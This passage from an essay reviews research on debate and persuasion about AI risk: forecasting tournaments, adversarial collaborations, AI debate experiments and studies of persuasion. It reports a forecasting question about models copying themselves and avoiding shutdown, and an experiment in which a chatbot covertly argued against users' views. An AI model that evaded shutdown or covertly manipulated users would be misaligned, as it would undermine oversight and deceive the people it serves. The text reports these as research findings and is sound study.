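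Election debates are an imperfect guide to debates about AI, because many voters have supported a party for years and hear about the candidates every day. Le Pennec and Pons note that debates between parliamentary candidates in poorer democracies changed votes substantially, possibly because voters there had little other information. The Harvard newcomers were similarly uninformed. If that comparison is right, a debate about AI risk should have its most lasting effect on people who have never heard the arguments. An organiser could test this by giving each listener an anonymous code and asking the same question again a month later.

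## Adversarial collaborations between sceptics and concerned experts

The audiences in Toronto, in New York and at Harvard heard the arguments once and had little time to think about them. In two projects, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, gave people on both sides weeks or months to work through the arguments together. If people disagree about AI risk mainly because they haven't listened to each other for long enough, these projects should have narrowed the disagreement.

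### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range predictions. They made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, describes four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasoning. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. These rewards gave participants an incentive to reveal evidence that helped the other side, which Davis had complained that debaters lack. The rewards worked best for near-term questions, since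 nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades.

The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% for catastrophe and 0.38% for extinction. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years but still disagreed about extinction.

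Critics doubted that this had been a fair test of argument. One participant said that discussion in the teams had dwindled, and another said they hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Scott Alexander pointed out that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and had to learn them while working on a dozen other questions.

### Eight weeks on one question

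The institute tried again in April and May 2023, with 22 people discussing only AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine superforecasters and two experts. All had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, and they had stood out for good reasoning and a willingness to work with others. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded the project and much other work on AI risk, recommended many of them.

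The sceptics began by reading Holden Karnofsky's essays on why this could be the most important century in history. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views before looking for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these hour-long calls. They also started discussions on a private forum and stepped in when they became combative. Specialists from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy answered the sceptics' questions in three further sessions. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

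All participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world's yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. The definition is narrower than the usual meaning of existential risk because it excludes a future in which AI permanently ruled over billions of living people.

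| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Mean at the start | Mean at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about five percentage points, but the other side's arguments explain little of this. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4 that March. A fourth had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, and a fifth gave no reason. The sixth had reconsidered how often other species died out after humans appeared, which is the only reason that sounds like an argument from the discussions. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, and their median rose slightly while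 their mean fell.

The strict definition of catastrophe doesn't explain the gap either, because the two sides disagree about much more than whether a few people in remote places would survive. The median concerned participant put the chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years at 32%, and the median sceptic put it at 1%.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible explanations for the disagreement: the two sides might not have engaged properly with each other, they might expect different things by 2030, they might expect different things later in the century and beyond, or they might reason differently about the world in general.

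### Whether the two sides understood each other

In a survey at the end, everyone named the best arguments on both sides, and the lists mostly matched. The concerned participants knew the sceptics' arguments that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger is largely theoretical. The sceptics could explain why their opponents expect alignment to be difficult and companies to be careless.

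However, the sceptics' list left out the concerned participants' argument that humanity will survive only if many things go right, as a reader pointed out under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project. This argument matters more than most because it is the mirror image of the sceptics' own favourite argument. The sceptics also put more stress than the concerned participants did on precaution, the idea that people should be careful about very bad outcomes even when these are unlikely.

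The survey was also easier to pass than an Ideological Turing Test, because the organisers compared the lists themselves and nobody had to tell believers from imitators. Some participants thought the other group still misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against this first explanation "moderate" in one place and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because the survey makes simple ignorance of the other side's case an unlikely cause, but someone can list an argument correctly without seeing why anyone finds it convincing.

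### The best crux and the 5% it would close

Participants made quick forecasts on 33 possible cruxes and spent about an hour on each of four more detailed questions. The strongest crux was whether, by the end of 2030, METR (an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would find that leading AI models can devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues paired every sceptic with every concerned participant, and some version of this question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 pairs.

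The pair in the middle of the ranking consisted of Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, who was concerned (both names are aliases):

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a finding | 15% | 31.5% | 16.5 points |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If METR reports the finding | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it does not | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A finding would widen the gap between them, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly react. The gap would narrow only if 2030 passed without a finding. Their combined estimates give a 22% chance of a finding, so the gap should shrink to about 21.7 points on average, roughly 5% less than now. The percentage reduction is the same, to the nearest per cent, on the logarithmic measure behind value of discrimination (VOD).

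The figure is so low for several reasons. Seventy years of the forecast period come after 2030, so most of what might settle the question will not have happened by then. The averaging rule also limits how far the sceptics can expect to move, since someone at 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of reaching 1%. Two people who disagree this much are also unlikely to share a decisive question about the near future, because they would probably have found it already.

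The 5% is also the effect of a single question. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask what people would think if several surprising things happened together, as they might if AI progress were very fast. The figure therefore doesn't show how much of the disagreement would remain after everything people learn by 2030.

The question's wording also causes problems. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on LessWrong found parts of it confusing, and thought that one of the required abilities was much harder than the others for a model that needs specialised hardware. The concerned participants also disagreed about whether a finding would be bad news. Some thought it would mean that danger was coming sooner, while others would be reassured that testers had caught the problem in time to act.

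### Why the two groups had different cruxes

The questions that mattered most to one group mostly left the other unmoved. The table gives median answers for some of the highest-ranked ones:

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens: concerned | Chance it happens: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.10% |
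| Experts whom the concerned side chooses accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.20% |
| The median superforecaster from the tournament puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Top superforecasters expect a technology that could kill everyone to exist by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 25% | 0.75% |

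The last row follows from what each side already believed. Many sceptics doubted that anything could kill every human being in a short time, so such a technology would remove one of their main reasons for calm. Concerned participants already thought a superintelligence would find a way. A theoretical solution to alignment would reassure people who fear misaligned AI because of theoretical arguments, but not sceptics who had never trusted those arguments.

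Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this is simple deference. If forecasters you respect become worried by 2030, they have probably seen something that would worry you too. But this gives the two sides no shared way to settle their disagreement. The question about alignment researchers would widen the gap on average, since sceptics would ignore the answer whatever it was. Riley, a concerned participant, would lower a 30% forecast to 15% if the researchers became less worried, but would raise it to nearly 34% if they didn't, which is more likely.

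The median person in each group would not change their estimate of the risk in response to several developments often discussed in public debate: the US economy growing by 4% a year until 2030, AI writing several of the most popular phone apps, or the government requiring tests before companies release a model. Most participants would change their estimate if the world economy grew by 15% in a single year by 2070, but they disagreed about the direction. Ten thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, and four saw no effect. Some regarded it as proof that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought it would prove only that such AI had arrived.

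All these conditional estimates are fragile. One question was about two AI disasters, the second larger than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that this would raise the risk to 37%. When the group spent an hour on a more detailed version, the median was 17%, lower than their starting estimate. People may not know what would change their estimates. Concerned participants often said that new policies would make little difference to theirs, yet several lowered them during those same weeks because politicians had begun to pay attention.

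### Agreement over a thousand years

The third explanation, different expectations about the longer term, has better support. Both groups thought that AI would probably outperform people at over 95% of economically valuable mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450, while three sceptics said it would never happen.

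The sceptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay. Some important tasks might still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. Robots, which an AI would need to gain power over the physical world, might improve more slowly than software. Society might also decide not to use the AI it had built. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that people would develop such AI by 2100 without widely deploying it, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

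At one participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average human well-being below four on a ten-point scale.

| When one of these outcomes first happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
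| Never in that time | 60% | 70% |

(The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median.) Over a thousand years, the concerned group put the chance of such an outcome at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%. On the original question, the concerned median had been more than 160 times the sceptics'. Most of the narrowing comes from the wider definition, since the ratio for the period before 2100 is already below five, and the rest comes from the longer period.

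This is new information about the sceptics, many of whom considered their own estimates alarming. One said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." It is weaker evidence that the two groups agree about what to do. Waiting to learn more is reasonable for someone who expects most of the danger after 2200, but not for someone who expects it by 2045. The two totals may also be close partly by chance, and nobody has shown any skill at forecasting a thousand years ahead.

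### Different starting points

Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that humans, who have survived for hundreds of thousands of years, would die out within decades. The concerned group found it stranger to suppose that people could live safely beside something much more intelligent, since many large animals died out after humans reached their continents.

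A concerned participant with the alias Teshi noticed that the estimate depends on which outcome is broken down into conditions. Sceptics tended to list what would have to go wrong and multiply the probabilities, while Teshi's side listed what would have to go right. With six conditions, each with an even chance, the probability of catastrophe is under 2% if catastrophe requires all six and over 98% if survival does. Neither calculation is valid until someone shows that the conditions are necessary and that the probabilities allow for how one condition affects the next. Debating those two points would have been more useful than debating the totals.

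Rosenberg and colleagues also found that concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics thought such arguments usually fail in a complicated world. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary questioned whether this was a difference in worldview. One objected that the concerned group might trust long arguments only about AI, and so could just be defending a favourite idea. Another thought the difference came from the positions rather than the people, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to give a theory of why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the past. The project covered only AI, so its results can't show which account is right. The organisers suggested repeating it on another subject, which would help to distinguish them.

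### Forecasts that have come due

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 of the tournament's near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, and both clearly beat a group of educated members of the public. Both groups of forecasters, superforecasters and experts, overestimated progress in climate technology and underestimated progress in AI.

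The experts' forecasts about AI were closer than the superforecasters'. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, models did much better than expected on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts. Experts had given these results and AI's gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad an average probability of 24.6%, while superforecasters had given them 9.7%. The experts' median date for the gold medal was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035.

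One result from the 2023 project points the other way. Participants estimated the chance that, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's list of 1900, or one of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a million-dollar prize each. The median sceptic said 20% and the median concerned participant 10%. An OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is one of the Millennium problems, so the sceptics were nearer, though both groups thought it unlikely.

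Neither group had expected its estimate of catastrophic risk to change much if AI solved a problem like Navier–Stokes. The median concerned participant put the risk at 20% if AI solved such a problem and about 24% if it didn't. The sceptics' figures were 0.12% and 0.10%. Alexander used the Navier–Stokes result against Pinker, but by the participants' own estimates, such evidence hardly bears on whether AI will kill everyone.

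Most of the other questions, including the one about METR, remain open until 2030. Before then, the institute could ask the same 22 people for their estimates again. They have already said what they would think after an AI solved one of these problems, so their new answers would show how well they predicted their own reactions.

### What to make of the lack of movement

One reading is that argument does little to change people's minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues take this possibility seriously, asking how much of people's belief comes from explicit reasons and how much from worldviews that are hard to explain or motives other than finding the truth. Two projects with capable, well-paid participants produced almost no persuasion, so we should expect little from a two-hour podcast.

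But the participants had mostly made up their minds beforehand. The sceptics had kept their low estimates through four months of the tournament, and many of the concerned worked on AI safety for a living. People who had never thought about AI might react differently, as the newcomers at Harvard did. The participants also exchanged arguments without gathering new evidence, whereas opponents in most scientific adversarial collaborations run an experiment together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed and 24% that nobody's had, while 41% gave more complicated answers, for example that they now knew when each side's idea held. These are self-reports, but they suggest that opponents can learn from each other when they have new results to discuss,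 though nobody can run a decisive experiment on extinction.

A sample of 22 hand-picked people limits what the project can show. The project is a poor guide to what sceptics in general believe, since the organisers chose its sceptics for their low estimates and nine of the 11 were superforecasters. It also had too few participants to rank many of the cruxes reliably. The sample matters less for the claim that patient, well-informed opponents can talk for weeks and still disagree, because a few clear cases are enough to show this. The larger tournament supports the same claim, although it isn't fully independent evidence, since the project's sceptics came from it.

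The most heated argument is about which side the participants' stubbornness counts against. One reader of the institute's summary thought the result should trouble the concerned side. This reader argued that superforecasters have a good record and would lose little by admitting that the risk is 2% or 3%, while people who work on AI safety have more at stake, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history. If they can't persuade such a panel that the risk is even 1%, the reader concluded, their case is probably too weak to overcome the general rule that long arguments about the future are wrong.

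The panel's failure to change its mind is modest evidence against the concerned side. Suppose a listener puts the chance that the concerned side is right at 20%. She thinks a sound case would fail to persuade such a panel half the time, and an unsound one would fail 80% of the time. On learning that the panel wasn't persuaded, she should lower her estimate to about 14%. To go much lower, she would need to believe that superforecasters nearly always recognise a sound argument about an unprecedented technology. Their record comes mostly from political questions that resolve within two years, and on AI they have lately done worse than the experts.

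The sceptics underestimated AI in the tournament, but that doesn't show that they were the ones who failed to listen. Some of them relied on the idea that technology takes longer than enthusiasts expect, and if that idea is wrong about AI, their forecast of 2450 looks much too late. Yet the sceptics of 2023 already expected AI to outperform people at nearly all valuable mental work this century, and still put the risk at about one in a thousand. Faster progress weakens their case about timing, but it doesn't settle whether such systems will want to harm anyone or whether society would stop them. The concerned group also heard the best objections of 11 careful critics and barely moved, so stubbornness doesn't distinguish the two sides.

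The project changed hardly anyone's estimate, and its main contribution was probably to describe the disagreement better. Most of the sceptics did not think powerful AI was far away, and most of the concerned group were not waiting for a jump in economic growth, though someone might have assumed otherwise before the project.

### Adversarial collaboration with AI assistance

Projects like this need a lot of work from neutral people. The institute's staff moderated dozens of calls, sorted the suggested cruxes and turned the best into questions precise enough to forecast. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used AI in an adversarial collaboration on a dispute in psychology about how readily people notice members of minorities (*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*). Philip Tetlock, who worked on both of the institute's projects, is a co-author of the paper.

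An AI assistant could make it practical to run such collaborations with hundreds of separate pairs, rather than 121 pairings of the same 22 people. Organisers could then randomly assign some pairs to work without discussion, which would provide the comparison group that the 2023 project lacked. An assistant could also draft summaries of each side's view for that side to correct, and propose tests that neither side had thought of. Its suggestions would still need checking, since the models that Dai and colleagues tested were barely better than chance at finding informative questions. Both sides might also distrust an assistant built by one of the companies they are arguing about.

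## Experiments on whether debate helps listeners judge correctly

Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's projects argued for weeks, but nobody could check whether the arguments had made their estimates of the risk more accurate. Other researchers avoid this problem by using questions with known answers. They test whether people who hear two opposing advocates answer correctly more often than people who hear one advocate or none.

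### Judges who cannot see the evidence

Much of this work comes from research on supervising AI. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge who knows less than they do. Their proposal depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie. The judges in these experiments are in a similar position to listeners at a debate on AI risk, who usually can't check what the speakers tell them either.

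The early results were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave people one written argument for each of two answers to a question about a short story, and the arguments did not make them more accurate (*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, 2022). The group then hired professional writers to add counter-arguments, which did not help either (*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, 2022). Sixteen judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time when given quotations from the story, and 72.2% when also given the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that chance could explain. The judges could also look at the story for up to five minutes, so they may not have needed the arguments.

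In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judge could not read the story. Two debaters who had read it each defended one of two answers. Most of the debaters in the study came from New York University's debate team. They could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judge read their speeches, replied with questions or comments, and decided when to stop. In the comparison sessions, a single adviser argued for an answer picked at random and so was wrong about half the time.

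Michael and colleagues found that judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and in 74% of 96 sessions with a lone adviser. They estimated that someone who knew the whole story would be right about 92.5% of the time, so debate closed most of the gap between guessing and full knowledge. However, the same 19 people served as debaters and judges, so unlike an ordinary audience, they knew from experience how a debater defends a wrong answer.

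*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar stories but replaced the human debaters with AI models. Its 21 judges, who had been trained and selected, were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with one adviser and 88% after a debate. Khan and colleagues warn that this result depends on debaters being able to show verified evidence, because a debater could otherwise invent a different story. Live debates about AI rarely have such a check. When Tegmark gave a badly wrong figure for the number of thalidomide victims, nothing on the screen marked it as unverified.

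### Contested claims and mistaken judges

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19 as the topic because, unlike an obscure science fiction story, it is something people have strong opinions about. Many people at a debate on AI have also already taken a side. The study recruited 68 judges, half of whom held mainstream views about the disease and half of whom doubted those views. The judges decided whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones, before and after three rounds of argument from AI advocates who cited sources.

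Rahman and colleagues found that debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while advice from a lone adviser who was wrong about half the time barely changed it (61.4% before, 60.0% after). Debate improved accuracy by about seven points both for judges with mainstream views and for those who doubted them. The 15.2-point advantage the paper reports for mainstream judges compares their accuracy after a debate (71.1%) with their accuracy after a lone adviser (55.9%), and about half of it arose because the adviser made them less accurate. The same gap for judges who doubted mainstream views was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

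When judges started with the right answer and the lone adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49% of the judges' final answers were still right. Someone who hears a single confident guest on a podcast about AI may be in a similar position, although real guests, unlike these advisers, usually believe what they say.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people across five formats, using topics that most people know little about. About half began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed. In the debates, two copies of an AI model each made three statements of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after advice from a single adviser.

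This is weaker support for debate than it seems. The debate group happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. The two groups finished only nine points apart, which could easily be chance with about 100 people in each format. Even judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after a debate were right only three-quarters of the time. Majority votes by small groups did somewhat better than individuals, at 62.5%, but discussing the debate afterwards made no difference.

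| Task | Right without help | Right after one advocate | Right after a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories that judges could skim | 75% | Not tested | 72% |
| Stories, human advocates | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Stories, AI advocates | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| COVID-19 claims, AI advocates | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
| Science and technology, AI advocates | 41–51% | 49% | 58% |

The gap between the last two columns depends heavily on how often the lone adviser is wrong. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which judges had help from various methods of checking an AI model's answers. No method produced better judgements overall than simply consulting a strong model, which was usually right.

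The results from Michael and colleagues suggest that listeners judge better after a debate than after hearing a lone adviser only if the adviser is right less than about 86% of the time. Their judges were right 60% of the time when the lone adviser defended the wrong answer, so they must have been right about 88% of the time when the adviser defended the right one. If they had listened in the same way to an adviser who was right 86% of the time, their accuracy would have been 0.86 × 88% + 0.14 × 60%, or about 84%, the same as after a debate.

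Debate is therefore most useful when listeners don't know how far to trust a speaker. Listeners are in this position on AI risk, since LeCun and Yudkowsky have both thought about AI for decades and at least one of them must be badly wrong.

### Longer exchanges and more skilled debaters

These experiments provide little evidence that longer debates produce better judgements. Adding counter-arguments did not help the judges in the 2022 study. Khan and colleagues let some judges question the debaters after each round, and these judges were exactly as accurate as those who only read a finished transcript. This is surprising, because judges who ask questions can steer the debate towards whatever they are unsure about. They also tried up to six rounds, but only with AI models as judges. Extra rounds did not make a strong model more accurate, and a weaker one became less accurate after two rounds.

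Michael and colleagues found a hint that debates can be too short. A quarter of the wrong judgements in their debates came after a single round, before either side could answer the other. A few more came when a judge switched sides and stopped at once, so nobody could challenge the new reasoning. But there were only about two dozen wrong judgements, and the judges chose when to stop, so hasty judges may have made mistakes for other reasons. Having an opponent evidently helped more than extra time did, since the debates averaged 2.7 rounds and the sessions with a lone adviser averaged 4.

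These experiments don't show whether the second hour of a podcast is useful. A session in the 2023 study contained about 1,000 words, whereas a two-hour conversation at 150 words a minute would contain 18,000. A longer debate could help people understand an argument too complicated to fit into 1,000 words, or it could exhaust them.

Better debaters seemed to help judges. Judges were right 84% of the time with human debaters, who argued more skilfully than the AI models of 2023, and 78% of the time with AI debaters. With lone advisers, they were right 74% of the time when the adviser was human and 80% when it was an AI. These differences could be due to chance, but Khan and colleagues found the same pattern with AI judges, who became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive and less accurate when lone advisers were. Skilled debaters probably help because they expose errors by their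 opponents that weaker debaters would miss. In 46% of the wrong judgements that Michael and colleagues examined, the debater with the right answer had failed to make good use of the evidence.

This benefit probably requires well-matched opponents. In the AI debates with human judges, both sides were copies of the same model. On stage, a fluent speaker can beat a hesitant one despite being wrong. Rootclaim made this kind of complaint about Peter Miller's memory for detail.

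The results apply best to claims about AI that people can check. If a speaker says that most AI researchers expect extinction, an opponent can read out what the survey found, much as the debaters in the experiments quoted from their stories. Speakers have no such text to quote on whether a future AI will seek power, so listeners have to compare analogies and forecasts. None of these experiments shows that debate helps them do that.

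### Answering a false claim in public

People who refuse to debate a view they consider absurd often worry that answering it will only spread it. The psychologists Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch tested this in 2019 with six online experiments on 1,773 people in Germany and the United States. Five experiments were about vaccination against an invented disease, and one was about climate change. All participants first heard or read an interview with someone who denied the science, and only some of them then got a reply from an advocate for science.

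In one version, the denier said that nobody should expect people to accept a vaccine until it is 100% safe. Some advocates answered with facts about how officials test each batch and how the risk of the disease compares with that of the vaccine. Others exposed the denier's technique by explaining that the demand is impossible to meet, since no medicine, not even aspirin, is completely safe. A third group did both.

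When no one answered the denier, listeners moved about half a standard deviation further from the scientific position than when someone did. Both kinds of reply reduced the damage by roughly similar amounts, between 0.2 and 0.33 standard deviations depending on the measure. Schmid and Betsch found no clear benefit from combining them, and no sign that a reply backfired, even among people who already distrusted vaccines. Exposing the denier's technique worked especially well with American conservatives, whom the denier had influenced more than liberals.

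These figures overstate what one person achieves by agreeing to a debate, because the denier spoke in every condition. If a refusal cancels the event, nobody hears the false claim. The experiment's comparison fits when the event goes ahead anyway, as it did at Yale when Malo Bourgon appeared without Dean Ball. According to the journalist Singal, Schmid and Betsch called public debate "only one building block" in fighting misinformation.

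Researchers studying vaccine debates knew which speaker was right, so they could count listeners' movement towards that speaker as a success. Neither side of the AI risk debate is known to be right, so the same shift of half a standard deviation would show only that an unanswered speaker persuades people. The finding is still a good reason to invite an opponent, whichever side a listener thinks is wrong.

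Exposing an opponent's rhetorical techniques is riskier when the truth is unknown. A sceptic could accuse people who want proof that AI is safe of demanding the impossible, and those people could accuse a sceptic who wants proof that a catastrophe will happen of the same thing. Both accusations sound clever, but neither settles whether the evidence is good enough to act on. Citing facts that listeners can look up is safer, and it worked about as well in these experiments.

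### When two speakers stand for a whole field

Inviting an opponent may mislead listeners into thinking that experts are evenly divided. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested this under conditions that should have made the mistake easy to avoid. Every participant saw a table showing exactly how many experts on a panel took each side of an economic question, or how many critics liked a film. Some participants also read two short comments, one from each side, and knew how the experimenter had picked them.

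People who read the comments were worse at telling questions on which the experts largely agreed from questions on which they were split. On the questions with strong agreement, they were also less likely to think that experts agreed enough to guide government policy. Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance* reports that they were about a third less likely to see a consensus. However, Koehler measured what people thought experts believed, not people's own beliefs about the economy.

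Research on climate reporting is more encouraging. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes experiments in which readers gave less weight to people who deny climate change after reading a statement that stressed how widely experts agree. The two findings are compatible, because a plain sentence about what most experts think may be easier to use than a table of numbers, and may reduce the distortion without removing it.

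Researchers have no consensus on the size of the risk from AI, so a debate can't hide one, but it can make their disagreement look simpler than it is. If one speaker puts the chance of extinction at 95% and the other puts it near zero, listeners may picture two opposed camps, although many researchers give figures in between. Koehler didn't test this kind of mistake, but his results suggest that showing the audience the survey figures would only partly prevent it.

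His finding applies more directly to questions on which AI researchers mostly agree. In Grace's latest survey, for example, most of them wanted safety research to have higher priority. A debate on this with one speaker on each side would make expert opinion look more evenly split than it is. An organiser could reduce the problem by choosing a motion on which experts are divided.

### Persuasion without accuracy

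Recent experiments show that persuasion can depend little on accuracy. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how far AI models and people could change listeners' minds about British policy in text conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did paid research and competed for cash prizes. They moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points on average, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more.

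AI's advantage seems to have come from making more claims. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, and more closely than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether the listener thought the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

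This gives some experimental support to the complaint about the Gish gallop, but it isn't conclusive, because the limit reduced a model's speed and length as well as its number of claims. The conversations also had no opponent. A second speaker might have challenged the false claims, or might have added another 37 claims for the listener to sort out.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when listeners were unsure of an answer, AI models in conversation with them persuaded them of false answers as easily as true ones. False arguments were relatively less successful with people who were confident of the truth. But 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so confidence was a poor guide to who knew the truth. Arguing for the truth helped human persuaders more than it helped AI models.

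Khan and colleagues, by contrast, found that debaters did better when they had the right answer. Their debaters faced an opponent and could show verified quotations, and either could explain the difference. If so, organisers who want listeners to judge correctly should include rebuttals and check sources rather than rely on persuasive speakers alone.

The change of opinion mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted listeners again five to ten months later, the effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Surveys taken as people leave a debate, like the one at Harvard, can't detect this fading.

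Effects can also shrink when people are free to ignore the subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot to use in daily life. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about one percentage point, which could be chance. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved support by 21 points.

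The hidden persuasion failed mainly because it rarely took place. Even after the researchers changed the app to encourage talk about the economy, 40% of that group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments paying people to discuss a topic probably overstate the effect of discussion outside the experiment. The same is true of debates about AI. If a debate moves its viewers by ten points but only one adult in a hundred watches it, average opinion in the country moves by a tenth of a point.

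The design also shows why persuasion is no evidence of accuracy. The chatbot argued against basic income with people who supported it, and for it with people who opposed it. A single open conversation moved supporters by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents by 0.22. The two groups moved in opposite directions, so they can't both have moved towards the best policy. A vote swing after a debate on AI risk isn't evidence of accuracy either, but this is harder to notice because the organisers report movement in only one direction.

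### Messages about AI risk and the missing trial

A few experiments have tested arguments about AI risk itself. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed people messages about existential risk to test Melanie Mitchell's idea that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. The messages made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as evidence against the simplest version of Mitchell's complaint, which assumes that each person has a limited supply of worry. It leaves open whether governments, funders and regulators neglect present harms when extinction dominates the discussion, since their budgets are fixed and money for one problem may well come out of another. The experiment also can't show whether the extra concern was justified.

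*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey that randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four texts. Three were warnings by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook; the computer scientist Bill Joy; and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose scenario is set in the near future. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither existential risk nor human-level AI.

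The fourth text provides the comparison group that the Harvard survey lacked. Comparing the three warnings with each other is harder, because a difference in their effects could come from the author, the style or the argument. Russell's text carries the authority of a famous expert, Aschenbrenner's is more vivid, and Joy's is mostly about technologies other than AI.

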